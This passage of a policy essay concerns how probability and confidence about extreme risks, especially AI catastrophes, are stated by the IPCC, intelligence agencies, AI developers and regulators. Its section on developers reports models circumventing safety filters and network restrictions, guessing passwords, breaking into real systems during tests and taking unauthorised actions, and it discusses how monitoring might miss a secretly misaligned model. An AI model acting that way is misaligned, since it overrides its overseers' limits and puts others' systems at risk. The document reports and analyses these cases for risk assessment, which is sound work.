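IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies and experts as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence isn't a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. A separate scale of seven terms describes likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

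The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015. It also has seven bands of likelihood, and it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write: "There is almost no chance that a terrorist group will release a virus designed with AI this year. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because we have good information on only some terrorist groups."

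The two scales use some of the same words for different probabilities:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance or remote, 1–5% |

Neither scale works for probabilities near zero. The IPCC's lowest term covers both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. If the event would kill everyone alive, those chances correspond to 40 million and 8 expected deaths. The American scale has no term for a probability below 1%, so an analyst who calls B's original 1 in 2,000 "remote" makes it sound at least 20 times as likely as it is. IPCC authors can avoid the problem by giving the number, which is the preferred option in their guidance.

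But the same guidance would often stop them from giving one. Authors may attach a likelihood to an event only if their confidence in it is high or very high. Where evidence is limited and agreement low, they should report the evidence and agreement but no likelihood or level of confidence. B would then read: "A pandemic designed with AI could kill a billion people within five years (limited evidence, low agreement)." This is honest, but a minister can't tell from it whether to worry more about B or about a flood. The rule is much less suitable for ranking risks than for a scientific assessment that can leave a question open, because it removes the number from the extreme risks, where the guidance says information about the tails matters most.

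Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest rating causes and effects separately, which partly solves the problem. An assessor could say that nobody knows how likely the release of such a virus is, and then add: "If a virus this contagious and this deadly spread worldwide, it would kill at least 100 million people (high confidence)." The reader learns that the doubt is about the release and that more research on the effects would change little.

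### When low confidence contradicts the probability

The probability and confidence scales are hard to keep apart, partly because the same things, such as the quality of the sources, affect both. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, criticised confidence levels in a paper that draws on information up to April 2019 and became public in 2024. It found that agencies defined the levels differently, that most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior readers were confused about what the levels meant.

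The paper illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Sylvania and Freedonia. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because someone who knows so little shouldn't be almost certain.

The same contradiction arises near zero. "One in a billion, low confidence" can't be anyone's overall estimate, because the chance of model error usually adds far more than that. If the figure is only the model's output, the assessor should say so and also report the overall probability. "One in 700, low confidence" is consistent as long as the 1 in 700 already allows for model error. A reader who can't tell whether it does may ignore model error or count it twice.

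Even experienced authors let a stated confidence level affect how they interpret a likelihood term. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed people who had written IPCC reports. Respondents gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the guidance defines the terms by fixed ranges. This reading is quite natural, but it means the two labels don't give separate information.

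In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began using percentages in two of its main product lines to show how likely a judgement was to be valid, according to a history published by the CIA. Letters showed its confidence in the sources, so a judgement could be marked "70%, B". The agency later dropped the experiment. Unlike the present scale, this format could have expressed a 0.05% chance.

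### Rating the knowledge behind a number

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Roger Flage proposed in 2009 that assessors state a probability and then rate the knowledge it depends on. The rating uses four criteria: how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable and relevant data there is, whether experts agree, and how well the process is understood. Knowledge is strong if it meets all four criteria, weak if it falls seriously short on any one, and medium otherwise.

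An assessor could write, "The probability is 1 in 700. Knowledge is weak, because experts disagree and there are no data on two of the three steps." The format works well for values near zero because it doesn't limit the probability an assessor can state. But a single serious gap makes the rating "weak", and every AI catastrophe has at least one, so the overall rating doesn't help compare them. The four answers are more useful than the overall rating. For B, scientists understand how epidemics spread but know much less about who would start one. For a loss of control over an AI system, they don't understand the process itself well.

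Australia adds a similar confidence rating to its risk matrix. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *National Emergency Risk Assessment Guidelines Handbook* (2020) tells assessors to record a consequence level, a likelihood level, the resulting risk level and then their confidence in the assessment. The Government of Western Australia's *State Emergency Risk Management Guideline* (2023) also has assessors rate their confidence before they set a priority.

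The levels of confidence run from "lowest" to "highest". New Zealand Civil Defence's *Confidence Table* gives criteria for each:

| Confidence | Past events | Scientific model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | None | None |
| Low | Anecdotal information | One that needs significant changes |
| Moderate | One of similar size in a comparable community | A relevant one |
| High | A recent one of similar size in a directly comparable community | A good one |
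| Highest | A recent one of similar size in the same community | One of the highest quality |

An Australian entry for B might read "Catastrophic, extremely rare, confidence low", which gives a reader more information than an entry on the matrix in Britain's National Risk Register. Low confidence can also be a reason for more work. AIDR describes a quick first assessment of every risk, then a detailed one of the risks that matter most, partly to give assessors more confidence in the result.

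These criteria favour dangers that a community has recently experienced. Astronomers can calculate the paths of large asteroids very accurately, but no town has a record of a large impact, so under a literal reading of the table their estimate could hardly rate above "low", and an estimate for human extinction never could. The table suits its usual users, such as the Shire of Dundas, whose *Dundas Consequence Table* applies the same criteria in a district of 1,084 people. For unprecedented events, an assessor should rate the evidence from experience and the evidence from theory separately.

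The confidence level also doesn't fix the matrix's range compression, because "confidence low" means only that the risk may be in the wrong cell. AIDR calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1 in 10,000 of the population. In a country of 27 million, that level covers everything from 2,700 deaths to the death of the whole population. The lowest likelihood level, which AIDR's *National Emergency Risk Assessment Guidelines* call "extremely rare", covers every probability below 1 in 10,000 a year.

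### Choosing with more confidence when more is at stake

None of these ratings comes with a rule for what a decision-maker should do differently when confidence is low. The decision theorist Brian Hill developed one in 2013 and later applied it to climate assessments with the philosophers Richard Bradley and Casey Helgeson.

The rule starts from the fact that the same evidence can support a precise statement with low confidence or a vague one with high confidence. An assessor who hesitates to say that B's probability is 1 in 2,000 may be quite sure that it is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 200. Hill therefore represents beliefs as nested sets of probabilities, with wider sets held at greater confidence. The decision-maker then chooses how much confidence the decision calls for. They can rely on the best guess for a trivial choice, but for a grave one they should rely only on claims that hold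 across a wide set.

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of an AI model that would save a million lives through new medicines but could be used to cause B. In one version of the rule, the government looks at the worst probability in the set it has chosen.

| Confidence required | Probabilities considered | Expected deaths at the worst of them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
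| Low | 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 | Release |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,250 | 800,000 | Release |
| High | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200 | 5 million | Hold back |

Since millions of lives are at stake, the government should ask for high confidence and hold the model back. It could still use the 1 in 2,000 figure for a small decision, such as which of two studies to fund first.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill think this gives the IPCC's two scales a purpose they otherwise lack. If authors reported several ranges, each with its own level of confidence, a planner building a sea wall could use a wide range, while one choosing bathing dates could use a narrow one. Most reports give just one range at one level of confidence, so readers with more at stake have no wider range to use.

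Critics doubt that a rational person needs sets of probabilities. In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga made this case with two bets. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But someone who thinks the claim's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and judges every bet by its worst case, expects to lose $5 on the first bet and $7.50 on the second. If the bets are offered one after the other, that person turns down both and misses the guaranteed $5.

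Hill can answer the objection when the stakes are $10. A bet that small doesn't require high confidence, so the person can use a best guess, and at any best guess at least one of the bets is worth taking. The objection still applies when the bets are in millions of lives, because Hill's rule then requires the widest sets of probabilities.

A supporter of expected value can also point out that the government didn't need a new rule to be cautious. If it accepts the bell curve described earlier, B's mean probability is 1 in 700 and its expected deaths are 1.4 million, more than the million lives saved. The two approaches disagree if the medicines would save two million lives. Averaging then favors release, while Hill's rule still favors holding back. Which is right depends on whether the bell curve is based on evidence. If it is only a convenient shape drawn through two guesses, the 1.4 million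 figure deserves little weight, and Hill's wide set more accurately describes what the government knows.

Hill's rule has a weakness for extinction risks that doesn't arise with small bets. The stakes are always as high as possible, so the government would always use its widest set, and the highest estimate in that set would determine its decision. Averaging also gives the most pessimistic estimate a lot of influence, but weighs it against the others. Hill's rule also gives little guidance if both options could end in disaster, for example if a government that holds back a safe model loses a race to a less careful rival.

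### What readers do with words and numbers

In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on 25 samples of the public from 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They understood the terms better when the numerical range appeared next to them in the sentence. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports from related work by Budescu that a separate table of definitions helps less than printing the numbers with the words every time.

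A drift towards 50% distorts estimates most at the ends of the scale. A reader who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 10% overestimates the probability by a factor of at least ten, and by a factor of a hundred million if the event has a one-in-a-billion chance. The same review cites a study in which people overestimated the risks of vaccine side effects that regulators call "very rare". Readers may also interpret a term according to the size of the harm, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, so "unlikely" might suggest a higher probability for an extinction than for a rain shower.

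Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust, as experts often fear. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people, and others read it with a numerical range or with words saying that it was uncertain. Those who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A range therefore seems less likely to reduce trust than a phrase like "there is some uncertainty".

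These were everyday statistics with modest ranges, but a realistic range for an AI catastrophe can span a factor of a thousand. The review mentions a study by Kreps and Kriner in which very wide ranges for COVID-19 deaths did lower trust in scientists. An assessor may have to accept that loss, because understating the uncertainty can do more damage when the estimate later changes. In a randomised trial, people who first read that vaccine effectiveness was certain lost more trust in the government after conflicting news than people who had read that it was uncertain.

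In experiments on eye protection and COVID-19 fatality rates, people trusted a claim less when a label said the evidence was low quality. Without a label, they trusted it about as much as when the label said "high quality". A risk register without confidence ratings therefore probably makes its weakest estimates look as solid as its best. The label should also give the reason for the rating, because "low quality" can mean that there are hardly any studies or that many studies conflict, and collecting more data is the obvious remedy only in the first case.

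Raftery describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few mistakes when they read the probability that the wind would be above 20 knots, and far more when they read the probability that it would be below. A regulator deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit should likewise see the probability that it does. When a probability is low, the report may also need to give its usual level for comparison. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, officials told the public only that the risk was low. This was true, but the risk was also 100 to 1,000 times the region's normal level.

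### A checklist for stating an estimate

An assessor can combine the best parts of these formats in nine entries, since no single format covers everything. This example for risk B uses invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with an AI model kills at least a billion people |
| Period | January 2027 to December 2031 |
| Conditions | Developers keep screening their users, and governments pass no new rules |
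| Central estimate | 1 in 700 (mean, with an allowance for model error) |
| Range | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200 (90% range), median 1 in 6,300 |
| Basis | A three-step model, with trial data for one step and expert judgement for the other two |
| Confidence | Low, because no comparable event has happened and experts disagree about misuse |
| Dissent | Of ten experts, one says 1 in 20 and one says under 1 in a million; their reasons are attached |
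| What would change the estimate | A planned trial of whether the model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks: 1 in 150 if it does, 1 in 2,000 if it doesn't |

Several of these entries follow existing rules. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors for a "traceable account" of how the evidence led to each finding. They also suggest that team members write down their own estimates before any discussion, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The dissent entry depends on this step, because disagreement may disappear during a long meeting. ODNI requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements, explain any change from earlier judgements and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change the current judgement.

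The last entry also lets a reader check the central estimate. The current figure must equal the average of the estimates that would follow the two possible trial results, weighted by how likely each result is. It does if the assessor gives the model a 15% chance of helping the novices, since 15% of 1 in 150 plus 85% of 1 in 2,000 is about 1 in 700. If the assessor actually thinks the model has an even chance of helping, the estimate should already be about 1 in 280.

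## What AI developers and regulators state about extreme risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, rates the model's overall alignment risk as "very low". This is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and so contributes to serious harm. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's capabilities, tests and risks. The card's section on alignment risk covers some of the nine entries on the checklist for stating an estimate:

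| Entry | Claude Opus 5, alignment risk |
|---|---|
| Event | "Significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models substantially enable |
| Period | Not given |
| Conditions | Anthropic monitors internal use as it did for earlier models |
| Central estimate | "Very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Range | Not given |
| Basis | Monitoring, behavioural tests, and tests of whether the model can act covertly |
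| Confidence | No rating, but the model's covert abilities give no reason for less confidence than before |
| Dissent | Not given |
| What would change the estimate | Not given |

If no time period is given, "very low" could describe the risk in one month or over the whole time the model is in use. The phrase also has no standard meaning. On the IPCC's scales, for instance, "very low" describes confidence, not likelihood.

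While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had sometimes tried to get around safety filters and network restrictions. In one case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and guessed common passwords to get back in. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its tasks and had no goals of its own, and found no sign that it was deliberately underperforming or deceiving anyone over long periods. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but that figure is hard to interpret without the total number of responses. Ten million responses, for example, could include nearly 1,000 attempts.

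Anthropic is much more precise about what it can measure. Its index of general capability combines results from many tests and gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 158.0 to 167.3. By September, a recalculation had lowered the score to 160.73. Readers can tell that this change is small by comparing it with the interval, which they can't do when a risk estimate of "very low" changes.

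### One label for a rising risk

Anthropic's "very low" risk label dates from October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from that summer's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also wrote that the errors it had found reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

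A reader can tell from these ratings that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by a tenth or a hundredfold. The verbal ratings cause range compression, just as an open-ended band on a risk matrix does.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in more detail in its Risk Reports, which cover all its models at once. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages and describes the position on 15 July, including an internal model that the company has no plans to release. It defines misalignment risk as an expected harm and divides the main part into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do and how likely that harm is to go unmitigated:

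| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm | Chance that nobody stops the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with chance) | Low |

This is an expected-loss calculation that uses words instead of numbers. It shows which factors matter, but ratings like "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied. For example, "somewhat low" could mean 1 in 5, and "very low" could mean anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. If the unrated harm is between a million deaths and the death of everyone alive, the middle row then represents anything from 0.2 expected deaths to 1.6 million.

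Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If they are bad at it, a clean monitoring record is reassuring. Suppose Anthropic initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and its monitoring would catch such a model 90% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers that probability to about 1%. If the monitoring would catch such a model only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 8%.

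Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, weakens this claim somewhat. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview on one test of covert action, but no higher on another. Anthropic judged that the argument still largely applied and kept its August rating. That may be right, but in the example above, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% would double the remaining suspicion to about 2%. A reader can't tell whether the actual change was smaller or larger.

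### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, three weeks after the Opus 5 card. It attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The testers had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had intentionally allowed internet access.

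When a risk is estimated to be near zero, it is often correct to raise its rating because of uncertainty, though this can look like confusing probability with confidence. Suppose an assessor gives a 99% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 9,100. If an incident leads the assessor to raise the chance of the higher figure from 1% to 10%, the average rises to about 1 in 990. The most likely value is still 1 in 100,000, but the expected loss is about nine times as large.

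The same Risk Report treats uncertainty differently for automated research, the danger that AI speeds up science and technology so much that it threatens international security. Anthropic kept this rating at "low" but said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy for the models and there were early signs that AI was speeding up the company's own work. Extra uncertainty therefore raised one rating but not the other. Both decisions could be right, since a risk can stay within a wide band while its average rises, but readers can't tell whether the two ratings include uncertainty in the same way.

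A third rating changed because a safeguard had not worked as Anthropic thought. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, the company made its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons less favourable after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The earlier ratings had relied on an argument with an undetected flaw, the kind of model error that Ord and colleagues warned about.

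METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also found problems with the February 2026 Risk Report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report doesn't adequately support that rating, partly because of weaknesses in its analysis. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from the public versions of its reports, which might have contained some of the missing support, but METR based its conclusion on unpublished material as well. Its criticism is of the evidence, and METR could still believe that the risk is very low.

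Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these reviews and mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), by a commentator who was at first sceptical of the reports, says they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose.

### Crossing a capability threshold

Developers often state whether a model has reached a certain level of ability instead of how likely it is to cause harm. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. In September it assigned the model to that level. The 2025 edition of the framework gives the example of a Critical model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" similarly.

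"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and it is true whether OpenAI thought there was a 5% or a 95% chance that Astra had the ability. Being certain about the ability still wouldn't establish the probability of a disaster, which also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well others defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues make this distinction by calling capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves.

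Suppose 100 people a year want to use a model to make a weapon, 1% of them get past its safeguards, and 1% of those succeed. On these invented figures, there would be an average of one successful attack a century. If a gap in the safeguards let half of them through, there would be one every two years. The risk would be fifty times higher, even though the model was no more capable and had crossed no new threshold.

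Anthropic's September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and blocks dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can have some of those blocks removed in Mythos 5.1. Because the two have the same underlying abilities, a capability threshold can't distinguish them, though the risks from releasing them may be very different.

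Capability thresholds are useful for deciding when to add safeguards, because a developer can test a model's abilities before anyone has been harmed. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use an existing kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon with that potential.

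Interpreting the tests takes a lot of judgement. On a virology exam with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. This precaution is sensible because wrongly applying safeguards does much less harm than wrongly leaving them out.

Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2 relied partly on a small comparison with Mythos 5, which it considered the stronger model in this field. Each run gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a close relative of it. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 in one run and none in another. Two failures in two runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, by the same reasoning as the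 rule of three. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale, though it also had other evidence about the model's weaknesses.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemists thought it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The card reports this disagreement instead of only an average, so this part fills in the checklist's dissent entry. More detail on why the third chemist disagreed would let readers judge whether the model had failed or the chemist had asked for something unusual.

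### A threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly quantitative. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI.

Failing a suite of automated tasks used to be evidence that a model lacked the abilities it would need to speed up research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so the suite can no longer provide that evidence. Passing the tasks doesn't show that the model can replace a researcher, either. Anthropic now relies mainly on its own staff's experience, which is that the model isn't close to doing so.

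The company had surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, and on average they felt about four times as productive as they would be without AI. It still estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because if AI makes half of a project four times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.6 times faster. Speeding up two thirds of the work by that much would be enough to reach the threshold of two, so a modest error in measuring how people spend their time could change whether the estimate falls below it.

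METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten working days and suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. It concluded that the model probably cannot fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. This conclusion is more informative than "low" because it specifies a type of task and its length, so later tests could check it. METR assessed the model's ability but did not try to verify whether the model met Anthropic's threshold or estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

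### Confidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument for a claim about a system's safety, with evidence for each part. An engineer might argue that a model can't give serious help to cyber attackers because it fails certain tests, the tests cover the important skills, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied an existing method called Assurance 2.0 to such an argument and asked how confident anyone should be in its conclusion.

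They found it difficult to give a numerical answer. Such numbers are hard to defend partly because small doubts accumulate, as in the 30-step argument about the New York collider. If a safety case needs ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The model may be harmless even if the argument fails, so this doesn't mean an attack is 40% likely.

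Barrett and colleagues still found that trying to produce the numbers improved the safety case. They suggest ways to decide which possible objections to investigate first, which helps when developers have only a few weeks before a release. They also suggest ways to explain the remaining doubt to executives. Another proposal is to have language models play all the participants in a Delphi study of the argument's basic claims, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect than a meeting of human experts. However, copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, so their opinions aren't independent, and their agreement could make a weak estimate look well supported.

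Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases aren't meant to cover every danger or to estimate likelihood and harm. The researchers would use a quantitative risk model to supply some of the evidence in a safety case. For the cyber argument, a developer could use the model to estimate how much damage would follow if a given claim were false, and so identify which claim most needs checking.

### What the rules require

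Under the EU's code of practice, developers can express their estimates of systemic risk as a score, matrix, probability distribution or other suitable format. They can use words, numbers or both, so a developer can meet the formatting rule without giving a number. The code's examples include a single word, such as "moderate", and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high".

The code is stricter about how developers act on uncertainty, requiring them to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments and safeguards when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them and that specialists haven't agreed on what they are. The margin is also hard to check if the estimate is a word such as "moderate", because nobody can say how far that is from the limit.

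California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not define "material" numerically. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to disprove a claim that a risk is "low" than a claim that it is "below 1 in 10,000 a year".

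The law's definition of a catastrophe is also far broader than many others. The table shows the smallest death toll that counts under each definition and the expected deaths if an event of that size has a 1 in 1,000 chance:

| Where the definition comes from | Smallest death toll | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | About 50 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework, "severe harm" | Thousands | A few |
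| The 2025 Delphi survey of AI risks | 1 million | 1,000 |
| The 2022 tournament on existential risk | 800 million | 800,000 |

A developer could correctly report a "low" chance of catastrophe under any row's definition. A reader who didn't know which definition the developer had used could misjudge the expected deaths by a factor of 16 million.

Public bodies that assess AI along with other dangers have more freedom to say that they don't know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the evidence and disagreements about losing control of AI without settling on a probability. RAND, an American research institute, included AI in its 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, and rated the evidence as well as the risks. RAND's approach is the better model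 for a ranking because readers can see where a hazard's position depends on weak evidence. A review that gives no probability may be just as honest, but a minister can't use it to set priorities among hazards such as AI and asteroids.

### Should developers give numbers?

The best argument for describing extreme risks in words is that numbers make it look as if people know more than they do. If Anthropic wrote "1 in 9,100", readers would assume the figure came from measurement. A number is also easy to manipulate when permission to release a model depends on it. If an estimate multiplies three uncertain probabilities, reducing each by slightly more than half makes the result ten times smaller, and an outsider might find each change reasonable.

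A developer can avoid false precision simply by reporting a wide range. If it reports "probably between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", it claims little knowledge but still rejects an estimate of 1 in 50. Manipulation is a more serious problem, but verbal ratings are easier to manipulate than numbers. A developer that wants a favourable rating can just call the risk "low". With numbers, it would have to alter three probabilities, and a reviewer could at least ask why each one changed.

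Jackson and colleagues add that numbers let regulators compare systems and work out how much a safeguard helps. They also think a quantitative model is worth building before all its numbers are available, because building it reveals assumptions and missing evidence. This agrees with what Barrett and colleagues found when they tried to quantify a safety case.

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but developers could give probabilities for smaller events that might precede a catastrophe. For example, in the spring of 2026 a developer could have estimated the chance that one of its models would break into a real system within six months. By August, readers would have known whether it happened, and a developer that had said 0.1% would have had much more to explain than one that had said 20%. One result proves little, but a few dozen such forecasts a year would show whether the people who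 call a catastrophe unlikely are usually surprised by what their models do.

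## Ranking measures and setting limits instead of ranking risks

Even if every estimate were right, the national agency couldn't decide how to spend its money just by ranking risks by size. There may be no known way to reduce the largest risk, while a smaller one may be cheap to reduce.

### Where the next dollar does the most good

In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) used simulations to compare the best possible way to spend a safety budget with spending guided by simple formulas, such as probability times impact. The simulated conditions favoured the formulas, since the inputs were independent and no measure affected how well another worked. Some formulas still achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction that the best plan achieved for the same money. Ranking the measures by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98–100%.

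The exception was the smallest budgets, which cover very few measures. Suppose one measure would avert 90 deaths for $60 million and another would avert 120 for $100 million. The first averts more deaths per dollar, but an agency with exactly $100 million would avert more deaths by funding the second.

The difference between ranking risks and ranking measures can be very large for catastrophes. Consider two invented risks:

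| | Risk P | Risk Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Available measure | $1 billion cuts the risk by 1% | $100 million halves the risk |
| Expected deaths averted | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost per death averted | $1 million | $200,000 |

P is a hundred times larger than Q, but a dollar spent on Q averts five times as many deaths. If P's probability is instead 1 in 1,000, its measure averts 10,000 deaths at $100,000 each, and the money is better spent on P. The two measures are equally good if P's probability is 1 in 2,000, or if it is 1 in 10,000 and the $1 billion cuts the risk by 5%.

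A fivefold error in either number is therefore enough to change the order, which is the main objection to ranking measures. Nobody has measured how much a safety test or a licensing rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. But an agency that funds the largest risk instead doesn't avoid the problem, because it is in effect assuming that money reduces every risk equally well.

A list of separate risks is even less useful when the risks share a cause. Suppose three risks have 1,000 expected deaths each, and all three require criminals to steal an AI model's files. A measure against any one of them costs $100 million and averts 300 deaths, or one death per $333,000. Better security costs $200 million and halves the chance of theft, which averts 1,500 deaths, or one per $133,000. An agency that works down its list of risks may never consider security, because theft isn't on the list.

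Once the agency has bought the security, each of the separate measures averts only 150 deaths, so the agency should recalculate after every purchase. Terrorists, unlike floods, can also respond to a measure. If they find one route blocked, they may try another, and the measure then averts fewer deaths than calculated.

### What it is worth to find out

The agency could pay for research into P's probability before it spends anything else. Suppose it has $1 billion and faces ten separate risks like Q, so it can avert 5,000 deaths by spending everything on them. If q is the chance that P's probability is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 10,000, spending the money on P averts on average

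1,000 × (1 − q) + 10,000 × q = 1,000 + 9,000q

deaths. That is more than 5,000 only if q is above 4/9, or about 44%.

At a q of 20%, P's measure averts 2,800 deaths on average, so the agency should spend the money on the ten smaller risks. If a study could first reveal the right figure, the agency would avert 5,000 deaths with a probability of 80% and 10,000 with a probability of 20%, which averages 6,000. The study has to come out of the same $1 billion. If it uses up a share s of the budget, and the remaining money is proportionally as effective, the agency breaks even when

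6,000 × (1 − s) = 5,000

which gives s = 1/6. The study is therefore worth up to about $167 million.

| Chance that P is 1 in 1,000 | Best choice without a study | Deaths averted without a study | Deaths averted with a free study | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ten risks like Q | 5,000 | 5,050 | $10 million |
| 20% | Ten risks like Q | 5,000 | 6,000 | $167 million |
| 44% | Either | 5,000 | 7,200 | $308 million |
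| 90% | P | 9,100 | 9,500 | $42 million |

Research is worth most when the agency is close to changing its mind, and nothing if no result would change the decision. For example, a government with enough money to pay $10 million for every death averted would buy all of these measures at either probability, so it wouldn't need the study to decide.

Real studies are also less reliable than this one. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, an alarming result raises q from 20% to 50%. P becomes only slightly better than the alternative, so the study is worth at most $31 million. If the study is right only 75% of the time, an alarming result raises q to 43%, just short of the switching point, so the study is worth nothing.

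This is a serious limitation for AI, because no available study could distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 that reliably. Research also takes time, during which the danger continues. The agency can still use the calculation to reject studies that couldn't change its plans and to favour research on single steps, such as trials of whether a model helps novices.

### Limits on risk in Britain and elsewhere

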